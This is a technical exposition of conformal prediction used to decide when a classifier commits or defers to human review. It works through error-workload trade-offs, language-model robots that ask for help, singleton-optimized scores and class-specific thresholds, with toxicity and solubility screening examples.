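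The paper goes too far in saying that conformal prediction can give no guarantee at all for singletons. A known miss rate and a known share of singletons together limit the error rate on singletons. In the two-class example above, a user could tell the two situations apart without any labels, because 90% of the sets are singletons in one and 10% in the other. But the user can't set the committed error rate by choosing the coverage target, because the upper limit may be 11% or 100%, and the user finds out which only after applying the rule.

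### Robots that ask for help

Sometimes the user wants to limit the error mass. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which bowl the person means.

KnowNo uses a language model to propose four possible next steps, adds the option "not listed here", and has the model assign a probability to each. Conformal prediction then keeps the plausible options, which form the prediction set. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the prediction set misses the correct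 option. A coverage target of 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of tasks succeed, including those where the person helped.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. The score of a sequence depends on the step where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. The guarantee then applies to the complete task, so the chance of failure doesn't build up from step to step.

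Here the robot's owner cares about the share of all tasks that go wrong, and a question that leads to the right action counts as a success. We can view the toxicity screen the same way. If the chemist never made a mistake, 93.9% of the laboratory's NR-AR records would be correct, but the chemist would have to examine 838 of every 1,000 molecules.

In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, at an 85% target, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the same language model chose correctly in 62% of cases. The guarantee also held with GPT-3.5, a weaker model for this purpose, which Ren and colleagues tested without the physical robot. The rate of correct plans was again 87%, but the robot would have asked for help more often, in 86% of cases.

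These results don't show how often the robot was wrong when it acted alone. It acted alone in 33% of the kitchen cases, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans were among the unaided ones, 39% of the unaided plans were wrong, about the same as the 38% for a robot that never asks for help. The true figure may be much lower, because sets with several options can also leave out the correct option. Someone deciding whether to leave the robot unattended would need that figure, and the 85% guarantee doesn't provide it.

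*Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) reports enough detail to compare error mass with error rate. Given 60 ambiguous requests, the system correctly inferred the missing information in 35, failed in 9 and flagged 16 as uncertain. If the 9 failures count as wrong commitments, the error mass is 9/60 of all requests, or 15%, and the error rate is 9/44 of committed cases, or about 20%.

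Much of the work after KnowNo has tried to reduce requests for help while keeping the success guarantee. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the language model generate an explanation before the conformal step, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the model to account for the conformal procedure. Ren and colleagues had noted that smaller prediction sets don't necessarily mean fewer requests for help, and suggested maximising the number of singletons instead. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies that objective to classification in general, balancing it against average set size. More singletons at the same α lower the ceiling on the committed error rate, but the rate itself may rise or fall, depending on how many of the additional singletons are correct.

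Other researchers have questioned the assumptions needed to infer task success from coverage, including the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In the kitchen test, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks succeeded, below the 85% target. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, therefore calibrate the language-and-vision model together with the robot's movement controller, and include a "none of the above" option for when no available movement would work. If the set contains only that option, the robot asks for a correction to its movements instead of clarification. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete attempts at a task to calibrate the threshold for requesting help, so that failures of execution count too.

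Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee also requires faithful help from the person. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that users always answer correctly, and tries to generate questions that are easier to answer. In the kitchen, where the robot asked for help in 67% of cases, a person who answered one question in twenty wrongly would cause up to three more failures per 100 tasks.

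## How do error and workload move with the coverage target?

Raising the coverage target can reduce the reviewer's workload. As α falls from a large value, the workload of the commit-on-singletons rule shrinks to a minimum and then grows. With two classes and pooled calibration, the committed error rate normally rises to a maximum where the workload is lowest, and then falls.

The three molecules from the first worked example show why the workload turns. Lowering α raises the threshold, so labels can join a prediction set but never leave it. Each molecule starts with an empty set, gets a singleton when its more likely label joins, and ends with a doublet when the other label joins too. With the same 19 calibration scores, the changes come at these values of α:

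| Molecule | p(toxic) | Empty set | Singleton | Doublet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.75 and above | 0.05 to 0.75 | Below 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 and above | 0.20 to 0.25 | Below 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 and above | 0.10 to 0.40 | Below 0.10 |

The rule commits on a molecule only while α is in that molecule's singleton range, which is wide for a confident prediction such as A's and narrow for B's. It commits on all three molecules only when α is at least 0.20 but less than 0.25. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe every two-class conformal classifier in terms of these ranges, whatever score it uses. The commit rate at a given α is the share of cases whose singleton range includes that α, and it falls to zero at both ends of the α scale.

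### Where the workload is lowest

Under pooled calibration with the score 1 − p(y|x), every prediction set contains only the ordinary classifier's answer when the threshold q is 0.5 (ties aside). Coverage then equals accuracy, so workload reaches its minimum of zero when α equals the classifier's error rate.

In a small sample, the α that gives the lowest workload only approximately matches the model's error rate. The model in the example was wrong on 3 of its 19 calibration molecules, or 16%, but workload was lowest at an α of 0.20 to 0.25. With 19 scores, the threshold changes only once for every 0.05 change in α.

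People with a good classifier can easily set the coverage target below the level that minimizes workload. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% and the user asks for 90% coverage because that is customary. The sets must miss the true label in 10% of cases, and wrong singletons can account for at most half of these misses. The rest are empty sets, so the user sends between 5% and 10% of cases to review. Raising the target to 95% would remove nearly all of this work, but the user would then accept all of the classifier's errors.

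With class-conditional calibration and the same α for both classes, workload also has a minimum, but at a slightly different α. Workload reaches zero when τ0 + τ1 = 1, where the rule misclassifies a share α of each class. The minimum is therefore at the α that equals the classifier's error rate when its cutoff is set to give both classes the same error rate. A user can also set a different α for each class, which moves the two cutoffs separately. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova observed the same fall and rise in abstention on their passport photographs.

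### A model with exact answers

We can calculate the whole curve if we assume that p, the model's probability of "toxic", is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that the probabilities are right, so that 30% of the molecules with p = 0.3 are toxic. The ordinary classifier's chance of error on a molecule is then p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, which averages 25% across all molecules.

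The true label's score is at most τ in two situations: the molecule is toxic and p is at least 1 − τ, or it is non-toxic and p is at most τ. Each has probability τ − τ²/2, so

P(score of true label ≤ τ) = 2τ − τ² = 1 − (1 − τ)².

With a large calibration set, this probability equals the coverage target 1 − α, which gives τ = 1 − √α. The set therefore includes only labels with a probability of at least √α.

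If α is at most 0.25, √α is at most 0.5 and every set contains at least one label. The rule commits when the less likely label has probability below √α, that is, when p is below √α or above 1 − √α. This happens for a fraction 2√α of molecules, so the workload is 1 − 2√α. Since no set is empty, every miss is a wrong singleton. The committed error mass is therefore α, and the committed error rate is α/(2√α), or √α/2.

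If α is above 0.25, a label needs more than half of the probability to enter the set, so doublets are impossible. The rule commits when the more likely label's probability reaches √α, which happens for a share 2(1 − √α) of molecules. The remaining 2√α − 1 get empty sets and make up the entire workload. Every empty set is a miss, so the committed error mass is α − (2√α − 1) = (1 − √α)². Dividing this by the committed share gives a committed error rate of (1 − √α)/2.

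| α | Coverage | Abstentions | Workload | Committed error mass | Committed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.468 | 53.2% | Empty sets | 36.8% | 10.0% | 15.8% |
| 0.40 | 60% | Empty sets | 26.5% | 13.5% | 18.4% |
| 0.25 | 75% | None | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.10 | 90% | Doublets | 36.8% | 10.0% | 15.8% |
| 0.05 | 95% | Doublets | 55.3% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | Doublets | 80.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

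The rows for 53.2% and 90% coverage give the same decision for every molecule. To enter the prediction set, a label needs a probability of at least 0.316 at 90% coverage and 0.684 at 53.2%. In both cases, the rule commits when p is below 0.316 or above 0.684. The molecules in between have doublets at 90% and empty sets at 53.2%, which accounts for the whole difference in coverage. Every α has such a partner at (1 − √α)². Zwart describes the same threshold swap, but here the user makes it by changing a single number. A reader who is told only the coverage could easily reject a screen with 53% in favour of one with 90% that treats every molecule identically.

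The table also shows that preventing each further error takes more reviews as coverage rises. Per 1,000 molecules, moving from 90% to 95% coverage prevents 50 committed errors and adds 185 reviews, or 3.7 reviews per error. Moving from 95% to 99% prevents another 40 errors and adds 247 reviews, or 6.2 per error. This happens because the prediction for a molecule at the edge of the review band has probability √α of being wrong, so the laboratory has to review about 1/√α of these molecules to prevent one more error, which is about three at α = 0.10 and ten at α = 0.01.

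Halving the committed error rate requires cutting α to a quarter of its value. A laboratory that wants at most 10% of its committed labels to be wrong needs α = 0.04 in this model, which gives a workload of 60%. Lowering the error rate to 5% requires α = 0.01 and raises the workload to 80%.

These figures are for an unusually uncertain classifier. Most useful models give more molecules a probability near 0 or 1, which moves the minimum to a smaller α and usually lowers the workload at high coverage targets. At low targets the workload can be higher, because a more accurate classifier produces more empty sets. For example, at 75% coverage, a classifier with a 5% error rate would return at least 20% empty sets, while the uniform model returns none.

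The figures in the table are also calculated as if calibration data were unlimited. Zwart shows that the coverage of a single calibrated rule follows a beta distribution that depends only on n and k. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the miss rate averages 9.9% with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. In the uniform model, miss rates within one standard deviation of that average give workloads between 28% and 47%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the range is 34% to 40%. Two laboratories with the same model and target could therefore need quite different numbers of chemists if both calibrate on small samples.

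### Three measured curves

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues drew error–reject curves for three two-class datasets, moving along each curve by changing α.

- **qsar-biodeg** has 1,055 chemicals with 41 features each, and the task is to predict whether a chemical biodegrades readily. The researchers used full conformal prediction, which compares each new case with all the labelled cases instead of setting a calibration set aside. They started from 100 labelled chemicals, predicted 200 others, and repeated this 100 times with reshuffled data.
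- **spambase** has 4,601 emails with 57 features. A random forest trained on 500 emails, split conformal prediction used another 500 for calibration, and each test had 100. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times.
- **California housing** has 20,640 cases with 8 features. Here too they used a random forest and split conformal prediction, but fed the true labels back in ten batches. The training set started at 200 cases and grew by 100 with each batch, while the calibration set stayed at 300.

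On spambase, the rule could reach very low error rates, but the researchers warn that the workload this requires might be unacceptable. The California curve combines ten successive models, each trained on more data than the last, so it describes regular retraining better than it describes a fixed rule.

The biodegradability curve differs most from the uniform model. Its workload never falls below about 60%, and some workloads occur at two different error rates.

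Workload has a floor because of the nonconformity score, which is the distance to the nearest chemical with the label in question. Under this score, a chemical can fit both classes or neither. A chemical that fits both keeps both labels until α is large, while one that fits neither loses both when α is still small. The ranges of α that leave each chemical with exactly one label may not overlap, and then no single α lets the rule commit on both chemicals.

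A minimum workload of 60% is high even for a score of this kind. At α = 0.5, the true label is in the set for about half of the chemicals. If the wrong label were included independently of the true one, exactly one of them would be in the set half of the time, and the workload would be 50%. A minimum of 60% suggests that chemicals tended to be either close to both classes or far from both. The minimum depends on the model and calibration as well as the data. A probability model with pooled calibration could reach a workload near zero on the same chemicals, though its error rate there might be too high to be useful.

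The two error rates have a related cause. In the uniform model, the rule always commits on the same molecules at two values of α with the same workload, so the error–reject curve retraces itself. With the distance score, it can commit on different molecules at the same workload, so the number of errors can differ. At a small α, it commits when one label fits very badly. At a large α, it commits when one label fits very well and the other fits less well.

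On the biodegradability curve, the smaller α gives the lower error rate, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues recommend choosing it. With other scores, the smaller α may not give the lower error rate. Suppose α = 0.05 gives 80% singletons and 20% doublets, and α = 0.20 gives 80% singletons and 20% empty sets. By the two-class formula, the committed error rate is 0.05/0.80, or 6.3%, at the smaller α. At the larger α it is (0.20 − 0.20)/0.80, or zero, because the empty sets account for all the misses. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) similarly notes that if a classifier gives 20% empty sets at α = 0.20, most of its other predictions are probably correct, but adds that such a result would be unusual in practice.

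A laboratory can estimate its own curve by applying the label-free formula (nα − e)/s at each α. Zwart treats such sweeps as planning tools because the exact guarantees apply to a rule chosen in advance, not to the best-looking point on a curve. After choosing α, the laboratory should therefore test the finished rule on separate labelled molecules.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the lowest achievable workload can be above zero, even under pooled calibration with probabilities that sum to one. A prediction set contains a single class only when the cutoff 1 − q falls between the two largest probabilities. With two classes, a cutoff of 0.5 always falls between them, but with three, there may be no single cutoff that does so for every case.

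In the earlier example of three solubility predictions, molecule E, with probabilities of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, gets a singleton only if the cutoff is above 0.41. Molecule F, with 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, gets one only if the cutoff is above 0.33 and no higher than 0.36. No cutoff meets both conditions, so every α sends at least one of the two molecules to review.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, a paper by Tao Wang, Yan Sun and Edgar Dobriban that appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, changes the score to get more singletons at the same coverage. The starting point is the problem

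minimise P(|C(X)| > 1) + λ E|C(X)|, subject to P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set. The first term is the share of cases with more than one label, the second is the average set size, and λ sets how much the size matters. The researchers don't solve this problem exactly, but use it to derive a score for each case:

1. Sort the labels from most to least likely.
2. For each k from 0 to K, plot a point for the set of the k most likely labels. Its horizontal position is their total probability. Its height is the cost of the set, which is λk, plus 1 if k is greater than one.
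3. Draw the lower convex hull of the points, the boundary a string would follow if someone pulled it tight underneath them.
4. Give each label the slope of the hull segment along which the set grows to include it.

The slope is the cost of adding labels per unit of probability gained. Once the labels are sorted, the running time grows linearly with K. The threshold then comes from the calibration scores in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

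For molecule E and λ = 0.2, the points are (0, 0), (0.58, 0.2), (0.99, 1.4) and (1, 1.6), and the slopes are 0.34, 2.93 and 20. Molecule D has probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Its point for two labels, (0.75, 1.4), lies above the line from (0.50, 0.2) to (1, 1.6), so it is not on the hull. The second and third labels therefore both get a score of 2.80, and D's set grows from one label directly to three. The second label adds the penalty for having more than one label, so the third adds much less to the cost.

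| Molecule | Singleton under 1 − p(y\|x) if the probability cutoff is | Singleton under the new score if its threshold is |
|---|---|---|
| D | Between 0.25 and 0.50 | Between 0.40 and 2.80 |
| E | Between 0.41 and 0.58 | Between 0.34 and 2.93 |
| F | Between 0.33 and 0.36 | Between 0.56 and 2.19 |

A threshold between 0.56 and 2.19 now commits on all three molecules. As the threshold rises, F goes to review first, then D, then E. Chow's rule would reject them in the same order, whereas with the usual score, a cutoff of 0.40 commits on D and abstains on E.

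As λ grows without limit, the new score becomes equivalent to the familiar 1 − p(y|x). At λ = 0, it gives Chow's rule, with a threshold chosen to meet the coverage target. The set is the single most likely label if the top probability reaches that threshold, and the full list of labels otherwise.

With two classes and any λ above zero, the new score gives the same prediction sets as 1 − p(y|x) at the same α, because both scores rank all possible labels in the same order. A two-class toxicity screen therefore can't reduce its workload by switching to the new score.

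### How many more singletons?

The paper compares the scores at 95% coverage, averaging over 100 random splits of each dataset. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 categories, TissueMNIST has microscope images of eight kinds of kidney cell, and MMLU has exam questions with four options, which the language model Llama-3.1-8B answered. ResNet152 and ViT-h-14 are image classifiers. Empty sets were extremely rare, so the workload is nearly equal to the share of sets with several labels.

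| Test | Workload with 1 − p(y\|x) | Workload with the new score | Average set size, usual and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 46.6% | 37.0% | 2.27 and 2.48 |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | 22.4% | 17.5% | 1.29 and 1.36 |
| TissueMNIST | 78.8% | 63.8% | 2.65 and 2.85 |
| MMLU | 67.5% | 58.7% | 2.43 and 2.48 |

Workload falls by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the sets grow only slightly on average. For each test, the researchers used separate tuning data to choose a λ near the bend in the curve of workload against set size.

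A different λ can reduce the workload further. For ResNet152, λ = 0 lowers it to 24.9%, but the average set then has 249 labels because every abstention returns all 1,000 categories. With λ = 0.01, the workload is 27.9% and the average set has about five labels, which would be far more useful to a reviewer who picks from the listed labels. If the reviewer instead examines each case from scratch, short sets don't help, and λ = 0 is the better choice provided the extra commitments are accurate enough.

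*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* doesn't report the error rate among singletons, so it's hard to tell how much of its gain is real. At λ = 0, a full list can't miss the true label, so every miss is a committed error. For ResNet152, these errors are about 5% of all images and 6.7% of committed ones. With the usual score, some misses are in sets with several labels, which go to a reviewer, so the usual score commits on fewer images but also makes fewer committed errors. Some of the extra singletons at λ = 0 may therefore only reflect a move along the same error–workload curve. Comparing the two scores at equal committed error mass would separate a real gain from such a move.

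## Why can one setting not reach every trade-off?

Zwart argues that tuning a single calibration parameter can't reach every combination of error and workload. For example, suppose a laboratory can review at most 20% of its molecules and wants at most 3% to have unreviewed errors. Even with a good model, there may be no coverage target that achieves both.

While the thresholds stay fixed, all molecules with the same prediction set get the same treatment, so the laboratory can choose from only a few combinations of error and workload. Moving the thresholds gives it more options, but if one coverage target controls both thresholds, those options lie along a single curve within the wider range that two separate targets would reach.

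### The region–class table

Zwart recommends keeping some labelled cases out of both training and calibration (an audit split) and using them to count how many cases of each true class fall into each region (each possible prediction set). The result is a region–class table. For SR-MMP, the Tox21 assay in which 768 of every 1,000 molecules got a single label, the table looks like this:

| Prediction set | Truly non-toxic | Truly toxic | Total |
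|---|---|---|---|
| {non-toxic} | 581 | 11 | 592 |
| {toxic} | 70 | 106 | 176 |
| {non-toxic, toxic} | 201 | 31 | 232 |
| Total | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |

The published figures are rates by true class and set size, and the cells above are derived from them by subtraction.

A laboratory can use this table to estimate the results of any rule that depends only on the prediction set. Workload, coverage and committed error mass are each a sum of cells, and the committed error rate is one sum divided by another.

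Moving a threshold only shifts molecules between rows of the same column, and the column totals stay the same because calibration doesn't change how many molecules are toxic. If some of the 31 toxic molecules with doublets get singletons instead, each is labeled either "toxic", which is correct, or "non-toxic", which is wrong. The laboratory can choose how far to move the threshold, but how many of the new commitments are wrong depends on the model.

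### Twenty-seven rules, few of them useful

For each of the three regions, the laboratory can answer "non-toxic", answer "toxic" or ask the chemist, which makes 27 possible rules. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the better label for the {non-toxic} region is "non-toxic" (11 errors), the better label for the {toxic} region is "toxic" (70 errors instead of 106), and the better label for doublets is "non-toxic" (31 errors instead of 201). That leaves eight rules, which differ only in the regions they send to review. The results per 1,000 molecules, all derived from the table above, are:

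| Regions sent to review | Workload | Toxic molecules missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42 | 70 | 112 |
| {toxic} | 176 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Doublets | 232 | 11 | 70 | 81 |
| {toxic} and doublets | 408 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| {non-toxic} | 592 | 31 | 70 | 101 |
| {non-toxic} and {toxic} | 768 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| {non-toxic} and doublets | 824 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

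A rule that reviews the {toxic} singletons and calls every doublet "non-toxic" needs 56 fewer reviews and makes 39 fewer errors than the commit-on-singletons rule, which reviews only the doublets. Because toxic molecules are rare, accepting a {toxic} singleton can be riskier than calling a doublet "non-toxic". Of the {toxic} singletons, 40% are non-toxic, while only 13% of the doublets are toxic.

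Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in errors. Zwart's 95% prediction intervals don't overlap: 52 to 90 per 1,000 for the false alarms and 20 to 46 for the toxic molecules with doublets. Estimates from the calibration data, where each molecule is judged by thresholds recomputed without it, give the same ordering by smaller margins. The alternative rule has 191 reviews and 57 errors, while commit-on-singletons has 208 reviews and 85 errors.

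A laboratory that screens for toxicity might still prefer commit-on-singletons, because it misses 11 toxic molecules while the alternative misses 42. The committed error rate does not reflect this difference. It falls from 10.5% under commit-on-singletons to 5.1% under the alternative, even though the alternative mislabels every toxic molecule on which it commits.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns about this problem and proposes measuring the error rate among committed cases separately for each true class. Under commit-on-singletons, the rates are 9.4% for toxic molecules (11 of 117) and 10.8% for non-toxic ones (70 of 651). Under the alternative, they are 100% for toxic molecules and 0% for non-toxic ones.

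A rule is undominated if no other rule is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. When the measures are workload and total errors, only four of the 27 rules are undominated: those with workloads of 0, 176, 408 and 1,000. When missed toxic molecules and false alarms are separate measures, 15 rules are undominated, including commit-on-singletons. A laboratory therefore has to decide whether to count the two kinds of error together or separately before it can dismiss a rule as wasteful.

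For NR-AR, the androgen receptor assay with few active compounds, the choice is even narrower. Commit-on-singletons, with 838 reviews and 61 errors per 1,000 molecules, is worse on both counts than calling everything "inactive", which requires no reviews and leaves 49 errors. Reviewing only the 88 {active} singletons and calling the rest "inactive" leaves 21 errors. The next undominated rule also reviews the doublets, which leaves one error but raises the workload from 88 to 926 reviews.

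### Prices and random selection

Gaps of this kind also appear if the laboratory assigns a penalty of 1 to each error and λ to each review. Reviewing a region is then worthwhile if its error rate without review is greater than λ. For SR-MMP, these error rates are 40% for the {toxic} singletons, 13% for the doublets and 1.9% for the {non-toxic} singletons.

| Price of a review, λ | Regions to review | Workload |
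|---|---|---|
| Above 0.40 | None | 0% |
| 0.13 to 0.40 | {toxic} | 17.6% |
| 0.019 to 0.13 | {toxic} and doublets | 40.8% |
| Below 0.019 | All | 100% |

As the price falls, the workload jumps from one of these values to the next. A laboratory with enough chemists for 300 reviews can't find a price that results in exactly 300.

It can fill the gaps by choosing some molecules at random. With a budget of 232 reviews, it could review all 176 {toxic} singletons and a random 56 of the 232 doublets, and call the remaining doublets "non-toxic". It should then expect about 34 or 35 errors, compared with 81 under commit-on-singletons at the same workload.

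On a graph of errors against workload, random selection can reach any point on the straight lines between the four undominated points, but no point below those lines. The laboratory from the opening example therefore can't reach its goal of no more than 30 errors per 1,000 with this classifier and these thresholds. Reviewing the 176 {toxic} singletons leaves 24 of its 200 reviews for doublets. Those 24 reviews prevent about three more errors, which leaves 39 per 1,000.

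Random selection also ignores differences in the doublets' predicted probabilities. If the model predicts toxicity reasonably well, doublets with a higher p(toxic) are more likely to be toxic. A laboratory that reviews only some doublets and calls the rest "non-toxic" should therefore start with those with the highest p(toxic), which requires moving a cutoff.

### One target for two kinds of mistake

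Class-conditional calibration lets the user move the two cutoffs separately. A user who sets the same α for both classes gives up that freedom.

The uniform model, in which p(toxic) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 and is always right, shows what this costs. Let the rule commit to "non-toxic" below a cutoff a, commit to "toxic" above a cutoff b, and abstain in between. A fraction p of the molecules with probability p are toxic, so the share of all cases that are missed toxic molecules, m, and the share that are false alarms, f, are

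m = ∫₀ᵃ p dp = a²/2 and f = ∫ᵇ¹ (1 − p) dp = (1 − b)²/2,

where the second integral runs from b to 1. The workload is w = b − a. Substituting for a and b gives

w = 1 − √(2m) − √(2f).

Half of all molecules are toxic in this model, so the share of toxic molecules that the sets miss is a². This share is α₁, the α for the toxic class. Similarly, α₀, the α for the non-toxic class, is (1 − b)².

Suppose the laboratory accepts missing a toxic molecule in at most 0.5% of cases and raising a false alarm in at most 8%. The first cap gives a = 0.10 and the second gives b = 0.60.

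| Targets | Cutoffs | Toxic molecules missed | False alarms | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ = 0.01, α₀ = 0.16 | 0.10 and 0.60 | 0.5% | 8.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 for both | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.16 for both | 0.40 and 0.60 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 20% |

The laboratory can meet both caps by reviewing half of its molecules if each class has its own target, but with a shared target it has to apply the stricter α to both classes and review 80%. Per 1,000 molecules, the extra 300 reviews prevent 75 false alarms that the laboratory was willing to accept. Values of α above 0.25 don't help, because they only repeat the same pairs of cutoffs.

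Zwart defines the attainable set of a family of settings as the combinations of rates those settings can produce. In the uniform model with two separate targets, the attainable set is the surface given by the formula for w. Within limits, the laboratory can choose any two of m, f and w, and those two determine the third. With a shared target, m always equals f, so choosing one quantity fixes the other two.

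Even with separate targets, the laboratory can't meet both caps at a workload of 40%. No rule based on p can do so, because the two-cutoff rule already commits on the molecules with the lowest risk of each kind of mistake. To meet both caps at that workload, the laboratory would need a better model.

### The threshold that moves the other label

Where doublets occur, the cutoff for each label depends on the other label's threshold, so the two targets are easy to confuse. To reduce the workload from 80% to 50%, the laboratory relaxed the target for *non-toxic* molecules, raising α₀ from 0.01 to 0.16. This change raised the number of "toxic" answers from 100 to 400 per 1,000 and left the number of "non-toxic" answers at 100.

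Of the 300 new singletons, 225 are correct and 75 are false alarms. The share of toxic molecules that get a correct label without review rises from 19% to 64%, although the target for toxic molecules hasn't changed.

### A solubility screen

Zwart explored an attainable set with data from AquaSolDB, a public collection of water-solubility measurements. The case study covers lipophilic compounds, which dissolve more readily in fat than in water. The calibration sample contains 319 of them, 53 soluble and 266 insoluble. The underlying model was trained on compounds with different molecular scaffolds, so the screen tests it on unfamiliar chemistry.

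For each class, the user sets α and an accepted risk δ that an unlucky calibration sample will leave coverage below the target. Each pair selects a single threshold, so the four numbers control only two thresholds. Many combinations produce exactly the same rule, and Zwart removed the duplicates before looking for undominated settings.

The search for undominated settings used only three counts, all of soluble compounds: those the rule wrongly excludes as insoluble (losses), those that get doublets, and those it labels correctly. The results below are for two of the undominated settings, per 1,000 compounds, with 95% planning intervals in brackets. "Waste" means insoluble compounds labelled "soluble".

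| | Cautious setting | Decisive setting |
|---|---|---|
| α for insoluble, soluble | 0.125, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| Doublets | 785 (663–896) | 514 (376–675) |
| Losses | 3 (0–35) | 12 (0–58) |
| Waste | 70 (27–130) | 13 (0–49), probably a misprint |
| Correct "soluble" | 7 (0–38) | 88 (40–155) |
| Correct "insoluble" | 135 (68–215) | 282 (196–375) |

The waste of 13 can't be right, because it makes the outcomes in the decisive setting add up to 909 instead of 1,000. A value of 104 would correct the total. Waste should also be higher in the decisive setting than in the cautious one, because it depends on the threshold for insoluble compounds, and the decisive setting has the looser target for that class.

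If that correction is right, the decisive setting requires 271 fewer reviews per 1,000 compounds but leads to 9 more losses and 34 more wasted compounds. Neither setting is better on all three measures, so the laboratory has to decide how much a lost drug candidate matters compared with a review.

The data support the difference in workload much better than the difference in losses. The intervals for doublets barely overlap, while those for losses overlap almost completely. In the sample, losses come to about one compound in the cautious setting and four in the decisive one.

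One is also the lowest number the method could have produced. There was no separate audit split, so Zwart tested each compound against thresholds computed from the others. The highest nonconformity score among the soluble compounds always exceeds a threshold taken from the scores of the remaining soluble compounds, however good the model is.

Zwart writes of the sweep that lowering the α for insoluble compounds suppresses losses. This conflicts with the geometry in the same paper. A loss occurs when a soluble compound's set excludes "soluble", and where doublets occur, this depends only on the threshold for soluble compounds.

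The cautious setting also shows why a laboratory should look at the regions after choosing the thresholds. Only 7 of its 77 "soluble" labels per 1,000 compounds are correct. About 20% of the compounds in the doublets are soluble, which is a higher share than among those labels. If the laboratory also sent the {soluble} singletons to review, its workload would rise from 785 to 862, but its errors would fall from 73 to 3. These figures come from about 24 compounds labeled "soluble", so a laboratory would want more data before relying on them.

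### When one setting is enough

A single setting is enough if the class probabilities are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. In the uniform model, the separate targets allowed errors on 8.5% of cases in total, with a workload of 50%. A laboratory that cares only about the total can get the same 8.5% with a shared α of 0.085, which lowers the workload from 50% to 41.7%.

With cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.60, the laboratory reviews molecules whose chance of being toxic lies between those values. For molecules just above the lower cutoff, the label "non-toxic" would be wrong 10% of the time. Molecules just above the upper cutoff are labelled "toxic", and that label is wrong 40% of the time. If the laboratory reviews some of the second group and labels the same number of the first group "non-toxic" instead, it makes fewer errors with the same workload. It can keep swapping until the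 chance of error is the same at both cutoffs, which gives Chow's rule.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this optimal rule and showed that the error rate can be calculated directly from the reject function, which gives the share of rejected cases at each threshold. In the uniform model, if the laboratory reviews every molecule with a chance of error of at least s, its workload is 1 − 2s. Raising s from 0.10 to 0.11 removes 2% of all molecules from review. About 10.5% of these will get a wrong label, which adds 0.21 percentage points to the committed error mass. Adding up these steps from zero to s gives a committed error mass of s². The laboratory can calculate this without true labels if it knows the workload at each threshold and can trust its probabilities.

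The last condition is the hardest to meet because the optimal rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses the true class probabilities, which nobody knows in a real screen. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) explains, users can put the model's estimates into the formula instead, but the proof that the rule is optimal doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

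### When the probabilities are only estimates

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto explain why a single threshold cannot correct such errors. In their example, two classes overlap, and the estimated probabilities are accurate where the classes are well separated but inaccurate where they overlap. The estimate for one class is too high near its edge of the review band, so Chow's rule accepts cases it should reject. The estimate for the other class is too low, so the rule rejects cases it should accept. Raising the single threshold fixes the first problem but worsens the second. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second fixes both.

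In the uniform model, suppose the classifier reports the square of the true probability, so a molecule with an 80% chance of being toxic gets a reported p of 0.64. The laboratory wants to review every molecule with at least a 20% chance of error. These molecules have true probabilities from 0.20 to 0.80, which the classifier reports as 0.04 to 0.64. A single threshold can't produce this review band because its band is always centred on 0.5. Class-related thresholds of 0.96 for "non-toxic" and 0.64 for "toxic" produce it exactly.

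| Rule | True probabilities sent to review | Workload | Toxic molecules missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.884 | 0.34 to 0.94 | 60% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 6.0% |
| Two thresholds, 0.96 and 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 60% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Two thresholds reduce the errors by a third at the same workload, even though both kinds of mistake count equally.

Class-conditional calibration would give the right cutoffs here even if no one noticed that the probabilities had been squared, because it sets each threshold by rank within a class and squaring doesn't change the ranks. An α of 0.04 for both classes gives cutoffs of 0.04 and 0.64 on the reported scale. Pooled calibration would leave the band centred on 0.5.

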